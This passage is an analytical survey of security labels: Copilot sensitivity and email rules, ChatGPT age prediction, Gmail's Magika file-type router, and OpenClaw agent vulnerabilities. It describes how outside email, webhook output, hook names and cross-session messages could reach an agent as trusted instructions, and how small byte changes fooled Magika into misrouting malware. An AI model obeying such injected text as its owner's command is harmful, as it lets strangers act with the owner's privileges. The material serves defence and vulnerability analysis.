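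In the independent case, the content check stops 80 sensitive files that the labels would have let through, but it also blocks 990 harmless ones, about 12 for every sensitive file it stops. Copilot's answers would then leave out material useful to employees. The 1% error rate produces this many false alarms because harmless files outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce the wrongly blocked files to 99. Microsoft's policies have a simulation mode, so an administrator can look at the matches before any blocking starts. A narrower rule that covers only the finance and personnel sites, where a larger share of files is sensitive, would also block fewer harmless files.

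### Labels on files that Copilot writes

Copilot produces documents as well as answers, and those documents need labels too. As a general rule, Microsoft gives each document the highest label among its sources. This is a form of the cautious propagation that FIDES and CaMeL, covered later, enforce in code.

Microsoft has extended the rule in stages. Copilot in Word has passed on labels to new drafts since early 2024. Files that users ask Microsoft 365 Copilot to generate in a conversation did not inherit labels automatically until the release of 1 July 2026, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), which draws on Microsoft's release notes. Before that, a user could turn a Highly Confidential conversation into a report with no label. Copilot now notifies the user if it can't apply a label, and the user should resolve the problem before sharing the file.

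Kusenberg tested the new behaviour on invented material about a company takeover, "Project Atlas", without using the label menu. The resulting Word report was labelled Highly Confidential. Copilot also wrote that the document had kept its classification, but Kusenberg doesn't count this as evidence because a language model wrote it. He relied on the label that Word displayed when he opened the file. This matters when checking such a system because later guardrails read the file's label, not what Copilot wrote about it.

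Inheritance labels new text according to its source, regardless of what the new text contains. A two-line meeting invitation drafted from a Highly Confidential plan gets the plan's label even if it reveals only a date and a room. The opposite error is more serious. A summary of an unlabelled sensitive file has no label to inherit, so it starts out as unprotected as the original.

Label inheritance can also fail in ordinary ways. "Highest" refers to a priority number that administrators assign to each label, so if they order the labels badly, Copilot can pass on the weaker of two. Users can replace an inherited label, or remove it if their organisation doesn't make labels mandatory. Microsoft also warns that the files Copilot generates for a user won't inherit a label that administrators haven't published to that user. This could happen if a company publishes its strictest label only to its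 legal team and someone outside the team uses Copilot with one of the team's files.

### Keeping out email from strangers

The labels discussed so far concern confidentiality. In 2026 Microsoft also added a DLP option based on where an email came from, which is closer to an integrity label. According to *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026), the rule compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with a list of the organisation's domains. If the domain isn't on the list, Copilot doesn't quote, summarise or otherwise use the email, and users who look for such information see a notice that the organisation has restricted it.

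This removes a direct route for prompt injection, but it also keeps Copilot from using a lot of useful mail. The shop's support staff could no longer ask Copilot to summarise customer complaints, because customers write from outside the organisation. That may be why the option is off by default. Administrators can choose which employees it covers, so the shop could apply it to the finance team and exempt support.

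The rule checks the sender's domain, not the email's content, so its protection depends on how reliably the domain indicates who wrote the text. When an employee forwards a stranger's message to a colleague, the new email has an internal sender, so the rule would presumably let Copilot read it, including the stranger's text. Mail from an employee's hijacked account would also pass. Conversely, the rule stops Copilot from reading mail from a trusted accountant whose firm has its own domain.

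Microsoft says that policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but they took much longer when Redmond (2026) tested new DLP features, including this option, for *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*. An administrator who tests a rule on the first afternoon could think it is broken when it is only slow, or assume that the protection is already working when it isn't. The option was still in preview in August 2026, and Asböck gives February 2027 as the scheduled date for general availability, about half a year later than Microsoft first planned.

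## The age label in ChatGPT

Labels in Microsoft 365 describe documents, whereas OpenAI labels each ChatGPT account by the user's age, as either under 18 or 18 and over. This label determines which safeguards apply. (Agent software can make similar decisions based on a sender's or owner's identity, as the later section on OpenClaw and LangChain describes.) An employee who doubts a document's label can read the document, but OpenAI can't check someone's age that way. It relies on what users say, how they behave and, in some cases, a selfie or an identity document.

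### From a stated age to a predicted one

ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and it asks new users for their age. At first, this answer alone set the label. Users who said they were under 18 got extra safeguards, so a 14-year-old could avoid them by claiming to be 20. MITRE's warning about protections that rely on user-controlled input applies to this design.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) announced plans to estimate whether each user is over or under 18. The rollout began on 20 January 2026, and the EU was due to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

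Age prediction serves mainly as a check on users who say they are adults. It can override a stated adult age, whereas OpenAI accepts a stated age under 18 without further evidence. The prediction is not fully independent of the stated age, which is one of its inputs, and OpenAI has not said how much weight it gives that input. Predictions can change, so an account that has had the adult version for years may move to the teen version.

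OpenAI has called the teen version ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system automatically places people in this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18.

### What the label changes

An under-18 label reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and material that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts with this label. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

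Other safeguards apply to everyone, so a minor with an adult label still has some protection. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) gives an example of where the label matters. By default, ChatGPT should not give anyone instructions for suicide. It should help an adult write a short story that depicts a suicide, but it should refuse the same request from a teenager.

The label is coarse. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated them.

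### Doubtful cases and corrections

OpenAI's stated policy is to apply the under-18 experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, so the label is supposed to fail closed. But OpenAI has not said how much doubt triggers this default, and the policy can't be as strict as it sounds. OpenAI has almost no information about an account in its first hour, yet Common Sense Media's testers could register as 19-year-olds and get the adult version without verifying anything.

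Adults with the wrong label can correct it through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it confirms that the person is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. No later prediction would then catch an error in the verified age.

In January, OpenAI promised that adults in this position would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. Its November help page says that adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time. But it warns that availability varies by account, and that a bug in the mobile apps shows the option to some people who can't use it.

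Correcting the opposite error, in which ChatGPT treats a minor as an adult, requires the teenager's cooperation. According to another OpenAI help page, when an account moves to the adult version, a user who is still under 18 can report this and go through age verification. Parents who receive a notice of the change can't verify their child's age themselves. They have to persuade the child to do it, even though the child would end up with a more restricted chatbot.

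### Who pays for each mistake

A minor with an adult label loses the teen protections, may see ads, and may get replies that OpenAI considers unsuitable for that age. An adult with a minor's label loses access to some content unless they give a face scan or an ID to a company they may not know. The first mistake can seriously harm a vulnerable child, while the second is usually an annoyance but can affect far more people because most users are adults.

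A standard result from decision theory shows how the two costs determine where to draw the line. Let *p* be the probability that a user is a minor, *M* the cost of treating a minor as an adult, and *A* the cost of treating an adult as a minor. Applying the adult label has an expected cost of *pM*, and applying the minor label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. The minor label is the cheaper choice when

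*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If labeling an adult as a minor is as bad as missing a minor, the system should apply the minor label only when the user is more likely than not to be a minor. If missing a minor is much worse, it should apply the label even when that probability is low.

| Cost of missing a minor, relative to mislabelling an adult | Apply the minor label when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
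| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |

Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports about 100 million under 18, so roughly one user in ten is a minor. If OpenAI considered missing a minor 19 times as bad as mislabelling an adult, it would have to give the teen version to everyone it knew nothing about. A stated adult age lowers the probability that a user is a minor, but by an unknown amount, because nobody has published how many minors give a false age. OpenAI has not published its cutoff for applying the teen version or how it weighs the two errors.

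OpenAI is also more likely to learn that it has mislabelled an adult as a minor than the reverse. Mislabelled adults notice missing features and complain, and those who verify their age give OpenAI proof that its prediction was wrong. A 14-year-old with the adult version has little reason to report it. If OpenAI adjusted its system mainly in response to complaints and corrections, it would tend to mislabel fewer adults but more minors.

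### The error rates that are public

OpenAI has published no error rate for either mistake. It acknowledged in 2025 that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age", and its help page says prediction is not perfect. The available numbers come from press reports of internal figures, all from March 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* repeated the figure. At that rate, 12 million out of 100 million minors would be misclassified each week. The real number could be much lower, because the system doesn't need to predict the age of minors who state it truthfully. If half of them did, 6 million would be misclassified at the same error rate. OpenAI may also have improved the system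 since then.

The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10% in internal testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That account does not specify whether the errors were minors taken for adults, adults taken for minors, or both. The direction matters because 10% of minors is about 10 million people and 10% of adults is about 90 million.

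No separate figure has been published for how often ChatGPT labels adults as minors, so the only evidence of this error comes from complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults found themselves in the teen version after the global rollout and worried that getting out of it would invade their privacy.

Both press figures became public because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. This would have made it more harmful to misclassify a minor as an adult, without changing how accurately ChatGPT predicted age. OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web attributes this to objections from staff, advisers and investors as well as to the error rate.

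### Accounts that said they were 13

When ChatGPT for Teens launched, one open question in Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* was whether OpenAI could detect teenagers who had given a false age. Their organisation, Common Sense Media, then tested this. Over seven days, testers writing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 conversations, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote during and after school hours, on subjects such as middle-school homework and summer camp. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

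ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13. This was evidence against the label, but acknowledging it did not change the label or prompt an age check. Common Sense Media worries that parents who see such a reply will assume teen protections are active.

One sentence may not justify relabeling an account, since the user might be a parent asking on a child's behalf or a novelist writing dialogue. Repeated statements over a week are stronger evidence, and OpenAI could respond by asking the user to verify their age without immediately changing the label.

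The test does not provide an error rate. It used only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a week may be too short for a model that considers usage over time. The testers were presumably adults imitating children, so some of their behaviour may have looked adult. Still, the system defaults to the teen version when its age estimate is uncertain, and its estimates for these accounts should have been uncertain.

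Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI treat all users as minors until it has verified that they are adults. This would cover most of the minors now mistaken for adults, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age or accept the teen version. Whether that tradeoff is reasonable depends mostly on how much the teen version protects its users.

Common Sense Media's tests on accounts with the correct teen label had mixed results. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt, both before and after the August launch. It was less reliable with violent role play, sometimes stating a limit and then writing the scene anyway. The testers also sent 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. After the launch, 23% of the replies included a crisis hotline, down from 33% before it, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted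 adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one.

A later study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also obtained harmful answers on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reported on 2 December. Its researchers were trying to get past the safeguards, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would see such answers. The accounts already had the right age label, so better age prediction would not have prevented these answers. The confidential emails that Copilot summarised were also correctly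 labelled.

### Regulators and the privacy objection

By October 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors, according to Fortune (2025). Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, found no ruling as of 3 October 2026 and said adults might have to prove their age too.

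Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* describes a California law that requires device makers and app stores to enforce age restrictions through an age signal. A chatbot could compare the phone's signal with its own age prediction, but the signal would be another upstream label, no more accurate than the information the device maker collected.

Age prediction raises a privacy problem even when it is accurate, because OpenAI has to analyse adults' habits and conversation topics to find the minors. Altman writes that people's AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive they will ever have. Identity checks add a second problem, because an adult wrongly labelled a minor must provide a face scan or an ID to correct the label.

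Altman concedes that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy but calls it a "worthy tradeoff" for protecting teenagers. In a text published by ConnectSafely, an online safety group, OpenAI describes its prediction system as "privacy-preserving". OpenAI also says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults can refuse to verify and keep using ChatGPT with teen protections. These are useful limits on how the documents are handled, but they do less to answer the objection to prediction. Adults can email OpenAI to object to prediction, but the only sure way to stop it is to verify their age, if their account offers that option, which means accepting one kind of data collection to avoid another.

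### Access for verified organisations

Some AI companies use verification to decide who gets a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has required developers to verify their organisation before using some advanced models since April 2025, according to the Chinese news article *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI accepts only physical government IDs, and each ID can verify one organisation every 90 days. These programmes require evidence before loosening restrictions, whereas ChatGPT generally gives the adult version to people who say they are adults and then looks for signs that they aren't. Requiring evidence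 first is practical when a few thousand organisations apply, and a wrong approval could give an attacker a dangerous tool. However, a legitimate researcher may wait for approval or never get it. A missing label can even shut out everyone. In June 2026, as Keegan's news site Sherwood also reported, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for all users, perhaps because it had no reliable record of each user's nationality.

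## File-type labels in Gmail's malware scanning

Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network that Google released as open source in February 2024, to predict the file types of email attachments. The predicted type helps decide which malware scanner examines the file. A malicious PDF needs a scanner built for PDFs, so a wrong label can send it to a scanner that is unlikely to catch it.

### How Magika identifies a file

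The most familiar file-type label is the extension, such as ".pdf" or ".docx" at the end of a file's name. Whoever names the file chooses the extension, so someone sending a banned program can give it a harmless one. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) adds that extensions and similar markers easily get lost when a file is copied or sent.

Magika identifies a file's type from its content rather than its name. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file, however large the file is. The network assigns a probability to each supported type, and Magika picks the most probable type that clears that type's threshold. If none does, it returns a generic label, either plain text or unknown.

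Older tools read content too, but most rely on handwritten rules, which can be brittle. One widely used tool recognises a certain line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested Magika on 1.2 million files of 113 types, and it had an average F1 score of 99%. F1 combines precision and recall. For PDFs, precision is the share of files labelled as PDFs that really are PDFs, and recall is the share of real PDFs that are labelled as PDFs. The best older tools scored 88% on the types they supported and 72% on all 113. Magika's advantage was largest on text formats such as source code.

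Magika 1.0, released in November 2025, covers more than 200 file types. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports better accuracy on code and configuration files but gives no overall accuracy figure. Google's project page, *Magika*, lists average precision and recall of about 99%.

These figures are for ordinary files. For the original version of Magika, Fratantonio and colleagues collected samples by extension and used simple rules to remove obvious mismatches. They also dropped any sample from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that an antivirus engine had flagged as malicious, because such files are more likely to have a disguised type. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels for training and testing, but it makes the 99% figure weak evidence of how well Magika identifies files designed to fool it.

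### From label to scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) describes malware detection as a three-phase process. A fast scan first looks for signs of known malware. If it finds nothing, a classifier selects one or more specialised scanners, such as those for PDFs or Windows programs. The selected scanners then examine the file more slowly and in more detail. Gmail uses Magika in the second phase, alongside older file-type classifiers.

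According to Google's launch announcement, *Magika* (2024), better file-type identification let Google send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners and cut the share of unidentified files to 3%. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that each day Magika sends scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files that would otherwise have gone unscanned.

But a specialised scanner can't catch a file that never reaches it. Suppose a PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch none. If attackers can get 90% of their PDFs sent to the wrong scanner, the system catches only about 10%. A perfect PDF scanner would hardly improve that figure, whereas cutting misrouting to 20% would raise it to about 79%. Testing the PDF scanner directly on malicious PDFs would not reveal the problem, because the test skips the routing.

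### Fooling the router

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested how easily an attacker could cause this failure. Their main test set had 1,130 files, ten of each type Magika then supported. Gmail used the same model that Google had published, so an attacker could study an exact copy.

The researchers also tested seven common formats, requiring that the altered files still work. Changing 13 bytes made Magika mislabel them 90% of the time, and with more changes every attempt succeeded. Thirteen bytes is less than 1% of what Magika reads, and a far smaller share of most files.

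The 90% failure rate applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole. To test the whole system, the researchers got permission from the Gmail team and sent an altered malicious PDF from one of their own accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it. This single test shows that the system could fail, but not how often it would. The researchers also had to get past Gmail's other defences, including rules based on file extensions.

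Magika's developers, Fratantonio and colleagues, never presented it as resistant to attack. They warned that attackers could use the published model to work out changes that would mislead it, and said that making it resilient would take significant work. Gmail used Magika because it was more accurate than the older classifiers on many important file types. For those types, Gmail's security then depended on how well Magika resisted deliberate deception, which the accuracy tests had not measured.

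Magika's label is harder to forge than a file extension because Google computes it from the file's bytes. But the sender still controls those bytes, so MITRE's warning about untrusted inputs also applies to a computed label, though less directly.

### Hardening the model

Gmail could stop using the public copy. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the private model different, against an attacker who lacked the exact model but could train imitations of it.

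| Change to Gmail's private model | Result against attackers with imitation models | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one imitation; much higher with many | Little |
| Keep secret which parts of a file the model reads | Above 90% success with many imitations | Little |
| Train on altered files as well | Resists small changes, but fails almost every time beyond the size used in training | Falls from 99% to 97% when training covers 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 |
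| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes | Little with light scrambling, large with heavy |

Gmail now uses the last of these. Before the model reads a file's bytes, the software scrambles them with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. The researchers trained the model on bytes scrambled this way, so it can still tell file types apart. A change that makes the public model mislabel a file is much less likely to work on the private one. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Extra rounds would still be fast, but they would hide the patterns the model needs to identify files.

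The drop in attack success from 90% to 20% is large, but the two tests involved different attackers. The attacker had the exact model in the earlier test, but in the later one had up to 512 imitations and no secret key. Someone who obtained the private model and its key could still succeed, as the paper acknowledges. Like Bedrock's random tag suffix, this defence relies on a secret, but the hardened model makes mistakes even if the secret never leaks. An attacker can send many files, so a 20% success rate is too high for Gmail to rely on the label alone.

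Publishing the original model made it easier to study and let outsiders look for weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues argue that such openness helps researchers build better defences.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong label

Other remedies allow for some labels being wrong. One is to send doubtful files to several specialised scanners. Magika's probabilities already rank the likely types, and Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that users could look at the top few, but did not test how well this works. The extra scanning could be modest. If each file normally gets one specialised scan, giving three scans to the most doubtful 3% would increase the total number of scans by 6%.

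It is hard to choose which files to treat as doubtful. An attacker can try to make Magika give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a system that relied on that confidence would not flag the file. Disagreement between Magika, the file extension and an older rule-based tool may be a better signal, because an attacker would have to make all three indicate the same wrong type or remove the evidence of a conflict. As with the second check on Copilot's files, this helps only to the extent that the tools make different mistakes.

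Gmail could remove the dependence on the label by running every scanner on every file, or by building one thorough scanner for all types, but either would take far more computing power. Google processes hundreds of billions of files a week. At 200 billion files a week, Magika's 5.77 milliseconds per file would occupy about 1,900 processors. A thorough scan taking, for illustration, one second per file would occupy about 330,000. The fast scan in the first phase already covers every file, but it mainly recognises previously seen malware.

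A safeguard that uses less computing power would be for each specialised scanner to check that it has received the right type of file. If a scanner for Windows programs receives a PDF, it should return an error instead of "no malware found", so that Gmail can try another scanner or hold the file. This would stop the system from treating an irrelevant scan as evidence that a file is safe. The check would not catch every misrouted file, because people can construct files that are valid as several types at once. Neither paper reports whether Gmail's scanners do this.

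### When browsers guessed for themselves

Web browsers faced the same problem earlier, and checking the label against the content created a new flaw. A web server sends a label called Content-Type with each file, which tells the browser whether the file is an image, a web page or something else. *MIME Sniffing*, the current standard from WHATWG, a group that maintains core web standards, explains that many servers sent labels that didn't match the content. Browsers coped by also examining the content, which is known as content sniffing. There was no common rule, so browser makers had to work out how their competitors' products guessed file types, and they didn't copy them perfectly.

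Suppose the online shop lets customers upload photos of faulty goods. It checks that each upload is an image and sends it to other visitors with an image label. If a visitor's browser reclassifies one of these files as a web page, it will run any code inside with the privileges of a page from the shop. An attacker could use this to steal the visitor's login credentials. The file would have been safe if the browser had followed the server's label and handled it as an image.

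Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song studied this flaw in 2009. They modelled how four major browsers guessed file types and compared the models with the upload checks that websites used. In one of their examples, opening a malicious paper on a conference-management website could submit a glowing review of that paper. In a mailing-list message that year, Barth wrote that mismatches between a site's guess and a browser's "often lead to exploitable vulnerabilities", and named Wikipedia as a site that guessed the types of uploaded files.

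Such a mismatch is dangerous because one stage decides whether a file is safe and another decides what to do with it, and each decision can be reasonable by its own rules. In Gmail's case, the altered PDF was a threat because Magika no longer identified it as a PDF but the recipient's computer could still open it as one. Programs on a single computer can also disagree. *Tug-of-War* (2017), a paper on how operating systems and applications handle files, notes that a sophisticated PDF reader may judge a file malicious and isolate it without notifying the operating system. A simpler reader on the same machine could then open the file without isolating it.

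Browsers could have solved the problem by always obeying the server's label, but this would have broken about 1% of web responses, according to *WebBlaze*, Song's slides on web security. Users would also have blamed any browser maker that did this alone, since they would notice only that the page worked in a competing browser.

The researchers instead proposed two restrictions on guessing. First, a guess must not give a file more power than its declared type allows. A browser may decide that a file labelled as one kind of image is another kind, but not that it is a web page. Second, the opening bytes that identify other file types must be distinct from those that identify a web page, so that a site and a browser using the same patterns don't reach conflicting answers. *Media Type Sniffing* (2011), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, turned this work into a common procedure.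 It told browser makers to avoid guessing where possible and to use the shared procedure if they couldn't. Browsers still have more room to guess when a label is missing. Under the draft, they may treat an unlabelled file as a web page if its opening bytes match.

Gmail can't make every recipient's computer use Magika, so a shared procedure is less practical for attachments. It could still prevent a guess from weakening protection by letting Magika's label add scanners to those selected by file extension, but never remove any. Gmail may already do some of this, since Nasr and colleagues found that extensions also influence where it sends files. The rule would have no effect on files without a useful extension. Those would need several scans or a cautious default.

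Google Chrome adopted both of the researchers' restrictions. Internet Explorer 8 adopted them only partly, but it did stop treating files labelled as images as web pages. The common procedure later became the WHATWG standard, though browsers have been slow to implement all of it. Mozilla's tracking entry for Firefox, GPHemsley's *Implement the MIME Sniffing Standard*, was still open after 13 years and depended on eight other unresolved entries.

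## Outside data recorded as trusted in OpenClaw and LangChain

Gmail can work out a file's type by reading the file, but an AI agent needs a record of where a message came from to judge its authority, because "send me the March invoices" could come from the agent's owner or from a stranger. OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent first released in November 2025, keeps such records. During 2026 its maintainers fixed many flaws in which the records were wrong, missing or ignored by the software.

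People talk to OpenClaw through messaging services such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. It can run commands on its owner's computer, read and change files, and send messages. A program called the gateway receives all input, assigns it to a session (one running conversation with the model) and applies the rules about tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust each other. The same page describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

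### Trusted and untrusted events

Much of the agent's input comes from events outside chat, such as a scheduled job finishing, a background command completing, or another program calling a webhook (a web address where the gateway accepts notices from other software). The gateway can pass these to the agent as system events, which OpenClaw's documentation says appear in the prompt as lines beginning with "System:".

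Some system events deserve trust, such as a reminder the owner scheduled. Others contain text from outside, and OpenClaw is supposed to mark those as untrusted. The mark affects how the event appears in the prompt (a later section covers whether models pay attention to it). OpenClaw's code also checks for untrusted events when it decides whether the agent may keep acting with the owner's privileges.

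### A flag that went missing: CVE-2026-44999

A webhook request can start an isolated job, in which an agent works in a new session separate from the main conversation. In one example from OpenClaw's documentation, the job summarises an inbox. The gateway can then send the job's result to the main session.

*CVE-2026-44999* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, reports that the output of a webhook-triggered job could enter the main session's queue without the field "trusted: false". The main session then showed that output as a trusted system event. (CVE numbers are standard identifiers for publicly disclosed flaws.)

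Suppose the owner of the online shop uses OpenClaw to watch the shop's mailbox. A stranger's email arrives, a webhook starts a job, and the job writes a summary that repeats some of the stranger's words. In the main session, the summary looks like a notice from OpenClaw itself, because the label marking the email as outside data was lost on the way and the default then labeled the summary as trusted.

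The flaw depended on events without the flag being trusted by default. Every piece of code that passed on outside text therefore had to set the flag. A developer who forgot would see nothing break, since the event still arrived and the agent still read it. If events were untrusted by default, forgetting the flag would make the owner's own reminders appear as untrusted text, and the agent might ignore them or lack the privileges to carry them out. That would be annoying, but the owner would notice and report it.

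Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of the maintainers' advisory, describes the fix. Since version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw has kept the untrusted label on these events and passed the flag through the functions that deliver job output. The advisory doesn't mention a change to the default, so a developer who adds another delivery route may have to remember to pass the flag.

### Why the maintainers called it "low"

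The maintainers rated the flaw as low severity because it could strengthen a prompt injection but did not directly bypass the gateway's login, tool policy or sandbox, the restricted environment where tools can run.

This follows from OpenClaw's general approach to security, which puts "identity first", "scope next" and "model last". Owners should first decide who can talk to the agent, then limit what it can do, and assume that someone may still manipulate the model. The project normally closes reports that show a prompt injection but no bypass of a firmer control. By that standard, a mislabelled event is a weakness in the layer that owners should rely on least.

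The argument is sound for an owner who has set firm limits on tools, but weaker for one who keeps OpenClaw's defaults, which let the agent run commands on the host computer without asking for approval. The project describes this as an intentional convenience for a single trusted operator. But it leaves fewer controls besides the label, so a successful injection can do more damage.

Others scored the flaw higher but disagreed about the harm. GitLab gives it 5.3 out of 10 and counts a small loss of integrity (an attacker could alter something) but no loss of confidentiality. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists a score of 6.3 from the security company VulnCheck, which counts a small loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity. Standard severity scores fit this kind of flaw badly because its only direct effect is a wrong word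 in a prompt, and any further harm depends on what the model does next.

### Other outside text in the trusted channel

Three advisories from the weeks before also describe outside data being recorded as trusted, but by different routes. In OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), the text came from a wake hook, a webhook that tells the agent something has happened. OpenClaw put that text into the trusted channel. The calling program had to present a secret token, which may be why the code trusted what it sent. However, the token only identifies the program, and a mail notifier with a valid token may still be passing on a subject line written by a stranger.

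The second route was metadata supplied with a webhook call. Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* covers CVE-2026-43534, in which metadata such as the hook's name became part of a trusted event. A developer who marked the message body as untrusted could easily overlook the name field. The fix cleans hook names and marks the resulting events as untrusted. OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) lists the flaw as critical.

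In the third case, according to OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), OpenClaw placed output from lower-trust background processes in trusted events, where it could influence later turns of the conversation. The owner may well have started the command, but its output can still contain text written by someone else. For example, a command that downloads a web page prints whatever the page's author wrote.

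Earlier flaws had let outside text into places that seem even less likely to contain it. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes a flaw that could put a Slack channel's topic or description into the model's system prompt. In another, the gateway logged parts of failed connection requests without sanitizing them. The maintainers saw a risk if someone later asked a language model to read those logs while debugging.

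### A privilege check with an incomplete list

An accurate label doesn't help if the code that should act on it doesn't check it. OpenClaw's agent used to run at regular intervals to handle waiting events. These runs, called heartbeats, could have the owner's privileges. OpenClaw was supposed to remove those privileges if the waiting events included untrusted content. David C's advice on confused deputies includes a similar rule.

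According to Corgea's copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-43566, the downgrade step could miss wake events from webhooks even when they carried untrusted content, so the run kept its owner-like privileges. The flaw first appeared in version 2026.4.7, around the time OpenClaw stopped treating wake events as trusted. The developers may have corrected the label without updating the step that was meant to read it. The fix added wake and hook events to the inspection and forces a downgrade when they are untrusted.

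GCVE's *GHSA-G375-H3V6-4873* (2026) describes a related flaw involving notices that a background command on the local machine had finished. The downgrade step recognised some formats of these notices but not the local ones, and the fix added the missing formats. OSV's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026) classifies the webhook flaw as an incomplete list, which also describes this one. A check that lists the events requiring a downgrade fails open whenever someone adds a new kind of event. Listing the few events that may keep the owner's privileges would be safer, though it would sometimes strip privileges from a harmless run.

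### Messages between sessions

An OpenClaw session can send a message to another session, for example to delegate part of a task. Until February 2026, the receiving session stored such a message with the role "user" and no record of its real source. CIRCL's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) explains that later stages therefore could not distinguish it from something the user had typed. If the sending session had just read a hostile web page, its message could pass on the page's instructions as if they came from the user.

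The maintainers call this a confused-deputy kind of problem and fixed it by adding a provenance field that marks the message as coming from another session. The role is still "user", because OpenClaw has to stay compatible with its model providers. For owners who couldn't upgrade immediately, the advisory recommended restricting messages between sessions and not relying on the role alone to decide what a message may authorise.

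Another flaw in GitLab's list similarly lost the sender's identity. A connected device without permission to approve commands could still approve one by sending "/approve" as a chat message. The gateway checked that permission on direct requests, but it ran the chat command through an internal client with higher privileges.

| What OpenClaw mislabelled or missed | Fixed in version | Published severity |
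|---|---|---|
| Messages from other sessions | 2026.2.13 | High |
| Text from wake hooks | 2026.4.8 | High (8.5) |
| Output from background processes | 2026.4.8 | High (7.3) |
| Hook names and other hook metadata | 2026.4.10 | Critical (9.3) |
| Local completion notices, in the downgrade step | 2026.4.10 | Moderate |
| Untrusted wake events, in the downgrade step | 2026.4.14 | Critical (9.1) |
| Output from webhook-triggered jobs | 2026.4.20 | Low (maintainers), 5.3 (GitLab), 6.3 (VulnCheck) |

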